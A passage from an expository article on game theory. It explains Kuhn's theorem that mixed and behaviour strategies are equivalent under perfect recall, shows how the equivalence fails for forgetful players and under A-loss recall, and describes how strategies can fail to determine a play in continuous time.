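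For the play b, the sum is 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5. The number N(Z) of grand strategies that lead to a play came from the same division of information sets into those the play crosses and those it misses, but with the number of choices in place of the bracketed sum.

We can also understand the result without algebra. Suppose the player makes all her random draws at home, one for each information set, and seals each result in an envelope. During the game, she opens an envelope only when she reaches its information set. The results in the envelopes together form an ordinary strategy, so she has drawn from a mixed strategy, but the plays have the same probabilities as if she had made each draw during the game. The proof by Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger works in much the same way. They fix the results of all the random draws, which turns a behaviour strategy into a strategy without randomness, and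 then apply the outcome map.

The envelopes fail for the absent-minded driver, who would have to open the same one at both junctions and would therefore never get home.

This half holds whether or not the player remembers her earlier choices. If the forgetful woman tosses one coin to decide where to hide the key and another to decide where to look, each of her four plays has probability 1/4. A mixed strategy with equal weights on her four strategies gives the same probabilities.

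### From a mixed strategy to a behaviour strategy

The other direction is harder, because a mixed strategy can correlate choices at different information sets. In the captain's original mixed strategy, for example, most of the weight on a goes with c, while most of the weight on b goes with d.

For a choice c at the information set H, the behaviour strategy uses the probability

β(c) = (weight of the strategies that allow H and contain c) / (weight of the strategies that allow H).

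All four of the captain's strategies allow her first information set. The two that choose a, ac and ad, have a total weight of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so she takes the penalty with probability 0.5. Only these two allow the information set where she shoots, and ac has weight 0.4, so she shoots left with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

Using the total weight on c, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, would be wrong, because she would then take the penalty and shoot left with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 instead of 0.4. The 0.2 comes from bc, but she never takes a penalty under bc, so it doesn't affect where her penalties go.

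In 1957, R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa compared a strategy to a book of instructions with a page for each information set. A player with a mixed strategy picks a book at random from a library, while a player with a behaviour strategy has a single book in which each page gives probabilities for her choices. To write a page of that single book, we discard every library book whose earlier instructions would have kept her from reaching that information set, and see how the remaining probability divides among the instructions on that page.

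#### One ratio for the whole information set

The player can't tell the nodes of H apart, so the formula must give the same probability at all of them. Proving that it does requires perfect recall.

Under Kuhn's definition of perfect recall, any strategy that allows one node of H allows them all, so the denominator is the same at every node of H. The numerator is also the same, because it counts the strategies in this set that contain c.

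The numerators for all the choices at H add up to the denominator, since each strategy contains exactly one choice from H. The ratios therefore add up to 1, as probabilities should.

In the key game, by contrast, ac and ad allow node 1, while bc and bd allow node 2, so the probabilities required at the two nodes can differ.

An example from Foo and Schipper's work on unawareness tests this step. A player chooses A or B at his first information set and C or D at his second, and his mixed strategy plays AC and BD with probability one half each. As far as he knows, he can reach the second set only by choosing B, so the corresponding behaviour strategy always chooses D there. But his opponent has a move he is unaware of that takes him straight to the second set, where he wrongly believes he has already chosen B. After that move, the mixed strategy plays C half the time, while the behaviour strategy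 never does. The player satisfies perfect recall, so the theorem also needs Foo and Schipper's condition against delusions. With that condition, their proof follows the same steps as the standard one.

#### Why the ratios cancel

Let Z be any play, and let H₁, H₂, …, Hₖ be the information sets at which player i moves along Z, in order. Call the choices she makes there c₁, c₂, …, cₖ. Let wⱼ be the total weight of the strategies that allow Hⱼ. Let wₖ₊₁ be the total weight of the strategies that contain all her choices on Z, which is σ[Z], her factor under the mixed strategy. Assume for now that w₁ to wₖ are all positive.

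She has made no choices before H₁, so every strategy allows it, and w₁ = 1.

A strategy allows Hⱼ₊₁ exactly when it contains c₁, …, cⱼ, which means that it allows Hⱼ and contains cⱼ. So the numerator of the ratio for cⱼ is the denominator of the next ratio:

β(cⱼ) = wⱼ₊₁ / wⱼ.

At the last set Hₖ the numerator is wₖ₊₁, by the same reasoning. If we multiply the ratios along the play, everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator:

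β[Z] = (w₂/w₁) × (w₃/w₂) × … × (wₖ₊₁/wₖ) = wₖ₊₁/w₁ = σ[Z].

If she never moves on Z, her factors under the two strategies are both 1. The factors therefore agree on every play, so the strategies are equivalent.

For the captain's play alc, the weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = 0.5 and w₃ = 0.4. The product is (0.5/1) × (0.4/0.5) = 0.4, as before.

The cancelling is easier to see in a longer game. Suppose a player with twenty turns in the dollar game gives each of her 21 reduced strategies a weight of 1/21. On her first turn she takes the money with probability 1/21. If she reaches her second turn, 20 of the plans are still possible, so she takes it with probability 1/20. The probability goes up each time, to 1/2 on her last turn. If her opponent never takes the money, the probability that she doesn't either is

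(20/21) × (19/20) × (18/19) × … × (1/2) = 1/21,

which is the weight she gave to the plan of never taking it.

A mixed strategy in this game is like a table of how long people live, and the behaviour strategy is like a table of death rates at each age. We can calculate either table from the other, as long as we divide by the number of people still alive, not the number born.

#### Zero denominators

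The formula for β(c) is undefined if no strategy with positive weight allows H. In that case, we can choose any probabilities at H. Foo and Schipper make all the choices there equally likely, and so does Sakos.

To see that this does no harm, take a play Z through such a set, and let Hⱼ be the first set along Z with wⱼ = 0. It can't be H₁, because w₁ = 1. So there is a previous set Hⱼ₋₁ with positive weight, and the formula does apply there. It gives

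β(cⱼ₋₁) = wⱼ/wⱼ₋₁ = 0.

The player therefore never makes the choice that leads towards Hⱼ. The probability of that choice is a factor in β[Z], so β[Z] is zero however we defined β at Hⱼ. Any pure strategy that contains all her choices on Z must allow Hⱼ, and σ gives no weight to such strategies, so σ[Z] is zero too. This completes the proof.

If the captain puts weight 0.5 on each of bc and bd, for example, she never takes the penalty, so we set β(a) = 0 and can choose any probability for shooting left. Each resulting behaviour strategy is equivalent to her mixed strategy.

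### There and back again

If we convert the captain's mixed strategy to a behaviour strategy and then back, we get a different mixed strategy.

| Strategy | Original weight | Weight after converting back |
|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| ad | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| bc | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| bd | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Both mixed strategies give the same probabilities to all five plays, whatever the goalkeeper does. They differ only in how they divide a weight of 0.5 between bc and bd, which doesn't affect any play because she doesn't shoot after b. A spectator who watched ten thousand of these penalties could estimate 0.5 and 0.8 very well but would learn nothing about the division.

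The new mixed strategy makes the choice between a and b independent of the choice between c and d. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem* (2020) introduces the term "product-mixed" for mixed strategies of this kind. With perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent product-mixed one, which we can find by converting the original to a behavior strategy and back.

Converting a behaviour strategy to a mixed strategy and back recovers the original probabilities at every information set that the strategy allows with positive probability. At the others, the first conversion preserves the probabilities, but the formula for the second has a zero denominator, so we can choose any probabilities there.

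The theorem therefore gives a one-to-one correspondence between classes of equivalent mixed strategies and classes of equivalent behaviour strategies, not between individual strategies. One behaviour strategy can have many equivalent mixed strategies, as in the table, and one mixed strategy can have many equivalent behaviour strategies, as when the captain never takes the penalty. All strategies in two corresponding classes produce the same probability distribution over plays.

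In the penalty game, we could have removed the surplus by merging bc and bd into the reduced strategy b, but merging isn't always enough. Kuhn poker, which Sakos uses as an example, has two players and a deck of three cards (king, queen and jack). Each player gets one card, followed by a single round of betting. The first player can bet or check. If she checks and her opponent bets, she can call or fold. She therefore has two information sets for each card, six in all, and 2⁶ = 64 strategies.

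In one of the game's equilibria, she bets with the jack a third of the time as a bluff and always bets with the king. With the queen she checks, and if her opponent then bets, she calls two-thirds of the time. She always folds a jack if she has checked and he has bet. She could carry this out with separate random draws. Or she could roll a die before the deal to choose among three plans with equal probability:

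| Plan | With the jack | With the queen, if he bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bet | call |
| 2 | check | call |
| 3 | check | fold |

No two of these plans are equivalent, so merging equivalent strategies won't simplify the list. The die also links her bluffs to her calls, because whenever she is ready to bluff with the jack, she is also ready to call with the queen. Separate draws would break this link and sometimes combine a bluff with a fold. But she never holds both cards in the same deal, so the link doesn't affect any play.

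This helps explain why the theorem holds. Some of the correlations in a mixed strategy are between choices that never occur on the same play, and we can drop them without changing the probability of any play. The rest are between earlier and later choices on the same play. A player with perfect recall knows what she chose earlier, so she can make her later probabilities depend on it.

### Looking for equilibria in behaviour strategies

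If one player replaces a strategy with an equivalent one, the probabilities of the plays don't change, so every player's expected payoff stays the same. This lets us convert Nash equilibria in mixed strategies into Nash equilibria in behaviour strategies.

If all players have perfect recall, replacing each player's mixed strategy in a Nash equilibrium with an equivalent behaviour strategy gives another equilibrium. Otherwise, some player could gain by switching to a different behaviour strategy. By the first half of the theorem, that strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy, so the player could also have gained by switching to it in the original equilibrium, which is impossible.

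The reverse also holds. A strategy without randomness is a behaviour strategy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1, so if no player can gain by switching to another behaviour strategy, none can gain by switching to a strategy without randomness. The payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from such strategies, so no player can gain by switching to a mixed strategy either.

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Sakos points out that this result and Kuhn's theorem together guarantee an equilibrium in behaviour strategies in every finite game with perfect recall. Bonanno's textbook uses only behaviour strategies from this point on.

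Behaviour strategies also take far fewer numbers to describe than mixed strategies. A mixed strategy for the first player in Kuhn poker takes 63 numbers, since the 64 weights must add up to 1. A behaviour strategy takes six, one for each information set. For a player with twenty information sets and two choices at each, a mixed strategy takes 1,048,575 numbers and a behaviour strategy takes 20. The six numbers are also easier to interpret, because a card player thinks about how often to bluff with a jack, not about weights on 64 complete plans.

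The theorem preserves the probability of each play, calculated from the start of the game, but a strategy that is best from the start may look less attractive when the player reaches a particular information set.

The issue came up early for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A strategy's security level is the expected payoff it guarantees whatever the opponent does, and an optimal strategy has the highest security level. With perfect recall, every optimal mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle* describes the usual conclusion that optimal strategies are as satisfactory in a game tree as in a table. But Ponssard (1974), in *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form*, discusses an example by Aumann and Maschler in which another strategy has a better security level than the behaviour strategy that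 comes from an optimal mixed one.

This can happen at a later information set but not at the start of the game, where equivalent strategies have the same security level. Suppose a smuggler hides a parcel in one of two bags, left or right, and a fair coin toss then determines whether an inspector may search one of them. If she searches, she gets 1 for finding the parcel and 0 for missing it. If she doesn't, she gets 0 when the parcel is in the left bag and 3 when it is in the right one, which has a hole in it. The smuggler loses whatever she gains.

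Let q be the probability that she searches the left bag, if she gets the chance. From the start, her expected payoff is q/2 if he uses the left bag and 2 − q/2 if he uses the right one. Her security level is the smaller of these, q/2, which is highest at q = 1, where she is guaranteed 1/2. But once the coin has landed so that she can search, always choosing the left bag guarantees nothing, since the parcel could be in the right one, whereas tossing a coin to choose a bag would guarantee 1/2.

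The inspector has only one information set, so her mixed and behaviour strategies are the same, and Kuhn's theorem is not the source of this conflict. Before the game, she can rely on the fact that the right bag would mean a heavy loss for the smuggler whenever she didn't get to search. Once she is searching, that loss no longer enters the calculation, and whether she should stick to the left bag depends on how confident she is that he took the possible loss into account.

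## What fails when a player forgets

The woman with the key has four strategies, ac, ad, bc and bd, and each leads to a different play. Suppose she tosses a fair coin before she hides the key. If it lands heads, she follows ac, hiding the key in the attic and searching there a year later. If it lands tails, she follows bd, hiding the key in the basement and searching there instead. This mixed strategy gives the plays ac and bd probability 1/2 each and the other two probability 0, so she always finds the key.

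No behaviour strategy can do the same. Let p be the probability that she hides the key in the attic, and q the probability that she searches the attic. She can't tell nodes 1 and 2 apart, so q is the same at both.

| Play | Probability with separate draws | Probability we want |
|---|---|---|
| ac | pq | 1/2 |
| ad | p(1 − q) | 0 |
| bc | (1 − p)q | 0 |
| bd | (1 − p)(1 − q) | 1/2 |

The second row requires p = 0 or q = 1. If p = 0, the play ac has probability 0, and if q = 1, the play bd has probability 0, but each of these plays should have probability 1/2.

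She can't come close. The product of the probabilities of ac and bd is p(1 − p) × q(1 − q). Neither p(1 − p) nor q(1 − q) can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16, and the smaller of the two probabilities is at most 1/4. Two fair coins give ac and bd probability 1/4 each, but then she finds the key only half the time.

Most of her other mixed strategies have no equivalent behaviour strategy either. A mixed strategy can give the four plays any probabilities that add up to 1, so she can set three of them freely, but with separate draws she can set only two numbers, p and q.

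A single draw before the game links the woman's two choices. To recreate that link during the game, she would have to always search the attic at node 1 and never at node 2, but she doesn't know which node she is at.

Forgetting an observation can have the same effect. In the coin game, suppose the player puts weight 1/2 on each of two strategies. In one she stays only after heads and guesses heads, and in the other she stays only after tails and guesses tails. She never guesses wrong. No behaviour strategy can match this, because she would have to stay half the time after either result and still always guess correctly after forgetting how the coin landed.

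### Why perfect recall is necessary

If a game is finite and every information set has at least two choices, then every player without perfect recall has a mixed strategy with no equivalent behaviour strategy (Kuhn's converse).

The proof generalises the key game. The version here is close to an argument by Foo and Schipper and assumes, as Kuhn did, that the player isn't absentminded. If player i lacks perfect recall, Selten's condition fails. Some information set H then contains a node t that follows one of her earlier choices, a, and a node t′ that doesn't. Let G be the information set where a is feasible, and let c and d be two different choices at H. We construct two strategies:

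- S_i contains all her choices on the path to t, and c at H.
- S_i′ contains all her choices on the path to t′, a choice other than a at G, and d at H.

In the key game, the player puts weight 1/2 on each of the strategies ac and bd. Suppose some behaviour strategy β were equivalent to this mixture.

Let the other players make the choices that lead towards t. S_i reaches t and continues with c. S_i′ never reaches t, because it doesn't contain a. Play therefore reaches t half the time and always continues from there with c, so β must choose c at H with probability 1.

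Now let the other players make the choices that lead towards t′. S_i′ reaches t′ and continues with d, so play follows this path at least half the time, whatever S_i does. β must therefore choose d at H with positive probability. But β already chooses c there with probability 1, so no such β exists.

The proof uses the requirement of two choices at G, where S_i′ needs an alternative to a, and again at H, where the two strategies need to choose differently. If the woman could search only the attic, the theorem would fail, because a single draw at node 0 would reproduce any mixed strategy even though she had forgotten where she put the key. It would also fail if a were her only choice at G. For example, suppose chance decides whether she has to sign a form, and she later forgets whether she signed one. Since she had no choice about signing, it can't be linked to anything she does later.

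The absent-minded driver can't replace a coin toss in the bar with separate random choices at each junction either, because those would sometimes take him home. Heymann and colleagues prove that perfect recall is necessary in their model as well, so the result doesn't depend on representing the game as a tree.

### One forgetful player or a team

We can also interpret a forgetful player as several people who have the same payoffs. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* treats the two descriptions as equivalent and gives bridge as an example. Bridge partners win or lose together, but each sees cards that the other doesn't, and they can't privately share information during the game.

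Suppose we model the partners North and South as a single player. This player knows North's cards when North bids but not when South bids, so it lacks perfect recall even though neither partner has forgotten anything.

On this reading, a mixed strategy is a plan that the partners coordinate before the game, for example by tossing a coin together to decide which of two bidding systems to use. With a behaviour strategy, they make their random draws separately. Each partner has perfect recall, so by Kuhn's theorem neither loses anything individually by replacing their own mixed strategy with draws during the game. But as a pair they lose the ability to link North's choices to South's.

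The key game also makes sense as a team problem in which one person hides the key and another searches for it. The two can meet beforehand, toss a coin and agree on the attic or the basement.

### Whether a forgetful player can follow a mixed strategy

It is less clear that one forgetful person could do this. *Imperfect-Recall Games* sets mixed strategies aside because coordinating choices across information sets would amount to a form of memory. Foo and Schipper likewise say that some mixed strategies aren't "playable" without perfect recall. For example, a player can't follow the plan "go left again if I went left before" if she has forgotten which way she went.

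Sealed envelopes don't avoid this objection. Suppose the woman tosses her coin at home and fills two envelopes, either with a and c or with b and d. She opens the first when she hides the key and the second a year later. If the second contains c, she goes to the attic and finds the key. But if she remembers how she filled the envelopes, the c also lets her work out where the key is. And if she can keep an envelope for a year, she could presumably keep a note about the key.

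The same objection also applies to some strategies without randomness. If the woman plans ac and remembers her plan, she knows where to look. The 1994 dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* distinguishes two kinds of information that strategies can add to a player's information sets when perfect recall fails. Mixed strategies can add both kinds, and behaviour strategies can add one. So banning mixed strategies doesn't guarantee that a player uses only the information the game gives her.

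Foo and Schipper also allow us to interpret a mixed strategy as someone else's belief about the player, in which case nobody has to toss a coin. A neighbour might know that the woman always uses the same place for everything but not know whether it is the attic or the basement. If he thinks the two are equally likely, he puts weight 1/2 on ac and 1/2 on bd.

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, regard behaviour strategies as more natural for games of imperfect recall, but accept that mixed strategies suit players who can plan everything in advance. This division seems sensible, because a team that met before the game can follow a mixed strategy, but a person who has to rely on the memory described by her information sets can't.

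### A game with no equilibrium in behaviour strategies

A finite game with forgetful players still has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, by Nash's theorem. But we can't always convert that equilibrium into behaviour strategies, and some finite games have no equilibrium in behaviour strategies. Wichardt (2008) gave an example of such a game in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*.

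As Čermák, Bošanský and Pěchouček (2016) describe it in *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games*, Wichardt's game is a zero-sum game between two players, and player 1 has the same four strategies as the woman with the key. *Imperfect-Recall Games* uses a variation about a penalty kick. The shooter chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She scores only if she chose the same side both times and the goalkeeper dives to the other side. He doesn't see her choices before he dives. Her payoffs are:

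| Shooter's two choices | Goalkeeper dives left | Goalkeeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | −1 | 3 |
| Right, right | 3 | −1 |
| One of each | −1 | −1 |

She gets 3 if she scores and −1 otherwise, so her expected payoff is four times her probability of scoring, minus 1. The goalkeeper's payoff is the negative of hers.

Suppose she uses a behaviour strategy that chooses left with probability p the first time and q the second. She scores with probability pq if he dives right and (1 − p)(1 − q) if he dives left. As in the key game, the smaller of these is at most 1/4. So for any p and q, the goalkeeper has a dive that limits her payoff to at most 4 × 1/4 − 1 = 0.

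When the goalkeeper's strategy is fixed instead, he leaves at least one side open at least half the time. By choosing that side twice, the shooter scores with probability at least 1/2 and gets an expected payoff of at least 4 × 1/2 − 1 = 1.

In a Nash equilibrium, her payoff would have to be at most 0, since otherwise the goalkeeper could gain by switching. It would also have to be at least 1, since otherwise she could gain by switching. No number satisfies both conditions, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behaviour strategies.

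With a mixed strategy, she can toss one coin to decide whether to choose left twice or right twice. If the goalkeeper also dives each way half the time, her payoff is 1 and neither player can gain by switching. This equilibrium depends on the link between her two choices, which no behaviour strategy can reproduce.

Lambert and colleagues respond by weakening the requirements for an equilibrium. In their "multiselves" equilibria, which extend Aumann, Hart and Perry's view of the driver to games with several players, each player controls only her current action and takes the rest of her behaviour as given. They prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium, and that with perfect recall their concepts agree with the usual ones.

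In the penalty game, both players tossing a fair coin for every choice is a multiselves equilibrium. If the shooter's other choice and the goalkeeper's dive are both fair tosses, she scores a quarter of the time whatever she does now. Her payoff is 0, although she could get 1 by changing both choices together.

A one-player example from *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows the drawback of this approach more clearly. The player chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice. She gets 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights and 0 for one of each. Choosing left twice is a multiselves equilibrium, because changing either choice alone reduces her payoff from 1 to 0. Two agents who can't communicate might well stay at this equilibrium, but a person who can plan both choices in advance has no good reason to. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts may be less relevant when players have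 more control over their future actions.

### A-loss recall

Some kinds of forgetting do less damage than others. Mamoru Kaneko and J. Jude Kline proposed a condition called A-loss recall, under which a player can lose information only by forgetting her own actions. The woman with the key has A-loss recall, but the player in the coin game doesn't.

We can see what A-loss recall preserves by comparing a game with a version in which the player remembers. Čermák and colleagues construct this version by splitting each information set so that two nodes stay together only if the player has made the same choices on the way to both. The resulting game has perfect recall.

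With her memory restored, the woman has eight strategies, but they reduce to ac, ad, bc and bd, the same four she had when she forgot. So with mixed strategies, she can produce the same probabilities of plays with or without her memory.

The 1994 dissertation proves that, in general, a player can use mixed strategies to play as if she had perfect recall if and only if she has A-loss recall. In the coin game, for example, a player who remembered the toss could always stay and always guess correctly. A player who forgets it makes the same guess after both results, so no mixture of her strategies can do this.

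Bridge partners, treated as one player, don't have A-loss recall either. When South bids, that player has lost information about North's cards, which North saw but didn't choose. No plan the partners agree on before the deal can do everything one player who saw both hands could do.

A-loss recall also preserves a connection between planning and acting. Čermák and colleagues cite earlier results that, in games with this property, a strategy is best from the start exactly when it is time-consistent, meaning that the player has no reason to revise it at any of her information sets. A revision here may change all her remaining actions, not only the next one. Otherwise the shooter's two fair tosses would count as time-consistent, since she gains nothing by changing only one of them.

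Without perfect recall, a sequential equilibrium may not be a Nash equilibrium, as Kline (2005) found in *Imperfect recall and the relationships between solution concepts in extensive games*. A-loss recall is enough to ensure that every sequential equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

But A-loss recall doesn't guarantee that an equilibrium in behaviour strategies exists. Wichardt's game and the penalty game both have A-loss recall, and neither has such an equilibrium. Čermák and colleagues prove that a two-player game with A-loss recall has an equilibrium in behaviour strategies exactly when the version with memory has one in which each player acts the same way in all the parts of any information set that we split.

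The penalty game fails this test. If the shooter remembers her first choice, then in every equilibrium she chooses left twice half the time and right twice half the time. She therefore always chooses left after left and right after right, so she behaves differently in the two parts of the information set that we split.

### Players who are unaware of some moves

Foo and Schipper represent a game with unawareness by several trees, and a player's information set may lie in a smaller tree that contains only the moves she is aware of. Given their condition against delusions, perfect recall still guarantees that every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, as in Kuhn's theorem. However, every mixed strategy may have such an equivalent even if the player lacks perfect recall.

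In one example, a single player is aware of two options, L and R, but not of two others, M and m. Taking M or m would make her aware of both, but she wouldn't know which one she had taken. The nodes that follow M and m therefore share an information set, which violates perfect recall. But she can't choose M or m while she is unaware of them, so none of her strategies can reach those nodes. The only choice that affects the play is between L and R, and she can randomise that with a single draw, so every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

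The proof for ordinary games fails here at its first step, which requires a strategy S_i that reaches the node t. Such a strategy always exists in an ordinary tree without absentmindedness, but in this case the player would have to choose an option she doesn't know about. Equivalence depends only on the parts of the trees that strategies can reach, whereas perfect recall also restricts the parts that no strategy can reach.

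In another example, the player learns about some moves and loses awareness of others as the game goes on. Each of her information sets has a single node, so she can again reproduce any mixed strategy with separate draws. But she lacks perfect recall, because she no longer knows about an action she was once aware of. Foo and Schipper consider weakening the definition of perfect recall to allow this, which might rescue the converse. They decide against it because such a player doesn't realise she has forgotten anything.

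They restore the converse by restricting the games instead. If a player's awareness stays constant along every path, and she has at least two actions wherever she moves, then she has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. They acknowledge that constant awareness is a strong assumption. It would be more natural to let players become aware of new moves as long as they never lose awareness of old ones, but the example with M and m shows that the converse can fail under that weaker condition.

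## Infinite games and continuous time

A grand strategy determines exactly one play even in an endless game, as long as play moves in distinct steps. In the wolf game, every node is finitely many steps from the root, so we can find the play by following the grand strategy from one node to the next. The same is true of infinitely repeated games and of Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining game, in which two people may exchange offers for ever. The number of options makes no difference either. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger let a player choose from a continuum, such as all prices between 0 and 1, and every strategy profile in their games still leads to one play.

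This method needs a next node. If a player can act at every moment of an hour, no moment comes directly after another, so we can't take even the first step.

### Three requirements

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2016), in *Extensive Forms*, list three requirements:

- (A0) Every play comes from some strategy profile.
- (A1) Every strategy profile leads to some play.
- (A2) No strategy profile leads to more than one play.

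Without steps, we can't find a play by following a profile, so Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger start from a complete play and check whether it fits a grand strategy. It fits if, at every decision node on the play, it follows the choice that the grand strategy contains. (A1) requires that at least one play fits each grand strategy, and (A2) that at most one does. Together they make the outcome map ζ a function, and (A0) adds that ζ reaches every play. Their framework satisfies (A0) without an extra condition because it excludes absentmindedness.

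Players need (A1) and (A2) to compare their strategies. A profile that fits no play has no payoff, and one that fits several plays may have several. In either case, we can't fill in the profile's cell in the normal form or check whether it is a Nash equilibrium.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger distinguish between complete and consistent rules. Rules are complete if they specify who can do what at every node. They are consistent if these instructions always combine into a definite result. A game in continuous time can have complete rules that aren't consistent.

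### Two strategies in continuous time

Suppose a single player chooses action 0 or 1 at every moment t ≥ 0 and sees all her earlier actions, so she has perfect information and perfect recall. A play is a function that gives her action at each moment. A node at time t is a record of her actions before t, and a strategy assigns an action to every such record.

Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger use this game to show both failures. With the names of the two actions swapped, their strategies are:

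| Strategy | Play if time moves in steps | Plays in continuous time |
|---|---|---|
| Play 1 exactly when some earlier action was 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | Infinitely many |
| Play 0 at time 0, and later play 1 exactly when all earlier actions were 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0, … | None |

In continuous time, the strategy "play 1 exactly when some earlier action was 1" fits more than one play. A player who always plays 0 follows it, because there is never an earlier 1. She also follows it if she plays 0 up to and including noon and 1 at every moment after noon. Up to noon she has never played 1, so 0 is correct. At any later moment she has already played 1 at some time since noon, so 1 is correct. The same argument works for any other time in place of noon. In a game with steps, this could not happen because somebody would have to play the first 1, which the strategy never allows. Here there is no first 1, because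 there is no first moment after noon.

The uniqueness proof for ordinary trees relies on a node where two plays separate by taking different actions, and no such node exists here. The last node shared by the play of constant 0 and the play that switches after noon is the one at noon, where both take action 0. At every later moment they are at different nodes. The two plays therefore never take different actions at the same node, so a single strategy can contain all the choices of both.

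No play fits the strategy "play 0 at time 0, and later play 1 exactly when all earlier actions were 0". If the player never plays 1, then at time 1 all her earlier actions were 0, so she should have played 1. If she plays 1 at some time t, all her actions before t must have been 0. But then she had also played only 0 before time t/2, so she should have played 1 at t/2 instead of 0. To follow the strategy, she would have to play 1 at the first moment after time 0, and continuous time has no such moment.

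In both strategies, the player's action depends on her earlier actions. If she couldn't observe them, a strategy would just assign an action to each moment, and exactly one play would fit it.

### Which trees work

The three conditions that characterise (A1) and (A2) concern what comes after an unfinished stretch of play. Call a play up to some point a history, and the rest of the play a continuation. A history may have a last node, like everything up to and including noon, or no last node, like everything before noon. In plain words, the conditions are:

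- **Weakly up-discrete.** After a history with a last node, every continuation has a first node.
- **Coherent.** After a history without a last node, at least one continuation has a first node.
- **Regular.** If a node comes directly after a history without a last node, every play that contains this history goes through that node.

If we can define a game on a tree, then every game on that tree satisfies (A1) and (A2) if and only if the tree meets all three conditions.

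Extending the step-by-step method shows why the conditions are enough. Weak up-discreteness guarantees a next node after every decision. If the play is still incomplete after infinitely many steps, coherence guarantees a node from which to continue. Regularity ensures that there is only one such node, which is necessary because the player has no opportunity to choose among several. We can then continue from that node, repeating the process as often as necessary. The argument works for any number of players, whatever they know.

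In Robert Aumann and Sergiu Hart's "long cheap talk", for example, players exchange messages for infinitely many rounds and then make a decision. That decision is infinitely many steps from the root, so the earlier proof doesn't cover the game, but the tree meets all three conditions.

The tree for continuous time is coherent and regular, but it isn't weakly up-discrete. The root is the last node of a history, and the nodes after it lie at all times after 0, but there is no earliest such time.

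This kind of failure can occur even without a continuum of moments. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger give an example that we can picture as a player who may stop at time 0 or at any of the times …, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2. The game ends if she lets them all pass. Suppose her strategy is to wait at time 0 and stop at every later opportunity. To stop at 1/3 she would have to let 1/4 pass, but her strategy is to stop there too. The same problem arises at every other opportunity after time 0. Letting them all pass also contradicts her strategy, so no play is consistent with it.

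Some trees fail even earlier. If we drop the option of stopping at time 0, the root no longer offers a choice. Every path from the root passes through infinitely many nodes, with no first node after the root, and any two paths coincide for a while. Starting along one path therefore doesn't rule out any other, and Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger prove that no choice can be available at such a node.

Subgame perfection and other concepts that examine later parts of a game require more than (A1), because a profile must lead to a play from every history, not only from the root. On regular trees, the two requirements are equivalent. But there is an irregular tree on which every profile leads to a play from the root, while some profile leads to no play after one of the histories. The irregular node provides an ending consistent with that profile, so (A1) holds despite the failure later in the tree.

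### A hole in the middle

The failures are easier to locate in another of their examples, the "hole in the middle", where one player makes all the decisions. Each play corresponds to a number between 0 and 1, and each node is the set of numbers still possible, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's version of a tree.

```
[0, 1]
└─ [1/8, 7/8]
   └─ [1/6, 5/6]
      └─ … (closing in on [1/4, 3/4], which is not a node)
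         ├─ left:   …, [1/4, 5/12], [1/4, 3/8], 1/4
         ├─ middle: 1/2
         └─ right:  …, [7/12, 3/4], [5/8, 3/4], 3/4
```

At each interval, the player can go on to the next one or stop at a number that the next one leaves out. The central intervals shrink towards [1/4, 3/4] but never reach it. The intervals on the left and right have no first member, because each comes after a larger one.

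Suppose she always goes on. Her choices at the central intervals leave all the numbers from 1/4 to 3/4 possible. Her choices at the intervals on the left lead to 1/4, and those at the intervals on the right lead to 3/4. The number 1/2 lies in none of the intervals on either side, so her strategy doesn't rule it out. Three plays are therefore consistent with her strategy, because the tree has no node where she could choose between left, middle and right.

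Small changes to the tree make each condition fail while the other two hold:

| Tree | Condition that fails | Strategy | Plays that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Regular | Always go on | 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 |
| Without 1/2 | Coherent | Go on at the central intervals, stop at all others | None |
| With [1/4, 3/4] added as a node | Weakly up-discrete | Go on until the new node, choose left, then stop | None |

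In the second tree, 1/2 is no longer a way out. Any number on the left lies in infinitely many of the intervals there, and her strategy is to stop at a different number in each. The same applies on the right.

The third tree adds the missing decision node, where she can choose left, right or 1/2, so "always go on" no longer leaves the direction open. But the left side still has no first interval, so a plan to stop as soon as she gets there can't work. Adding this node restores (A2) for this player, but (A1) still fails.

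### How modellers respond

As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note, Leo Simon and Maxwell Stinchcombe observed in 1989 that strategies in continuous time may lead to no play. Simon and Stinchcombe put a grid on the time axis, so that players move in small steps.

We can apply this to the two strategies above, with steps of length δ. The strategy that fitted infinitely many plays now leads to 0 for ever, however small δ is, so the grid selects one of those plays. The strategy that fitted no play leads to 0 at time 0, 1 at time δ and 0 from then on. As δ shrinks, the single 1 moves towards time 0 and disappears in the limit, which is again 0 for ever. But this play doesn't fit the strategy, under which she would have played 1. A grid therefore always produces a play, but the limit of these plays may not fit the original strategy.

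Modellers can also restrict the plays. Rapsch (2024), in *Decision making in stochastic extensive form II*, describes work that allows only certain piecewise constant plays, which can be used to build an extensive form for continuous time. Suppose every action has to last for at least a short time after it is taken. Then a player can't play 0 at noon and 1 at every moment after noon, and only the play of constant 0 fits the first strategy. Removing plays can't help the other strategy, because no play fitted it before the restriction, so the modeller also has to change the choices or exclude that strategy.

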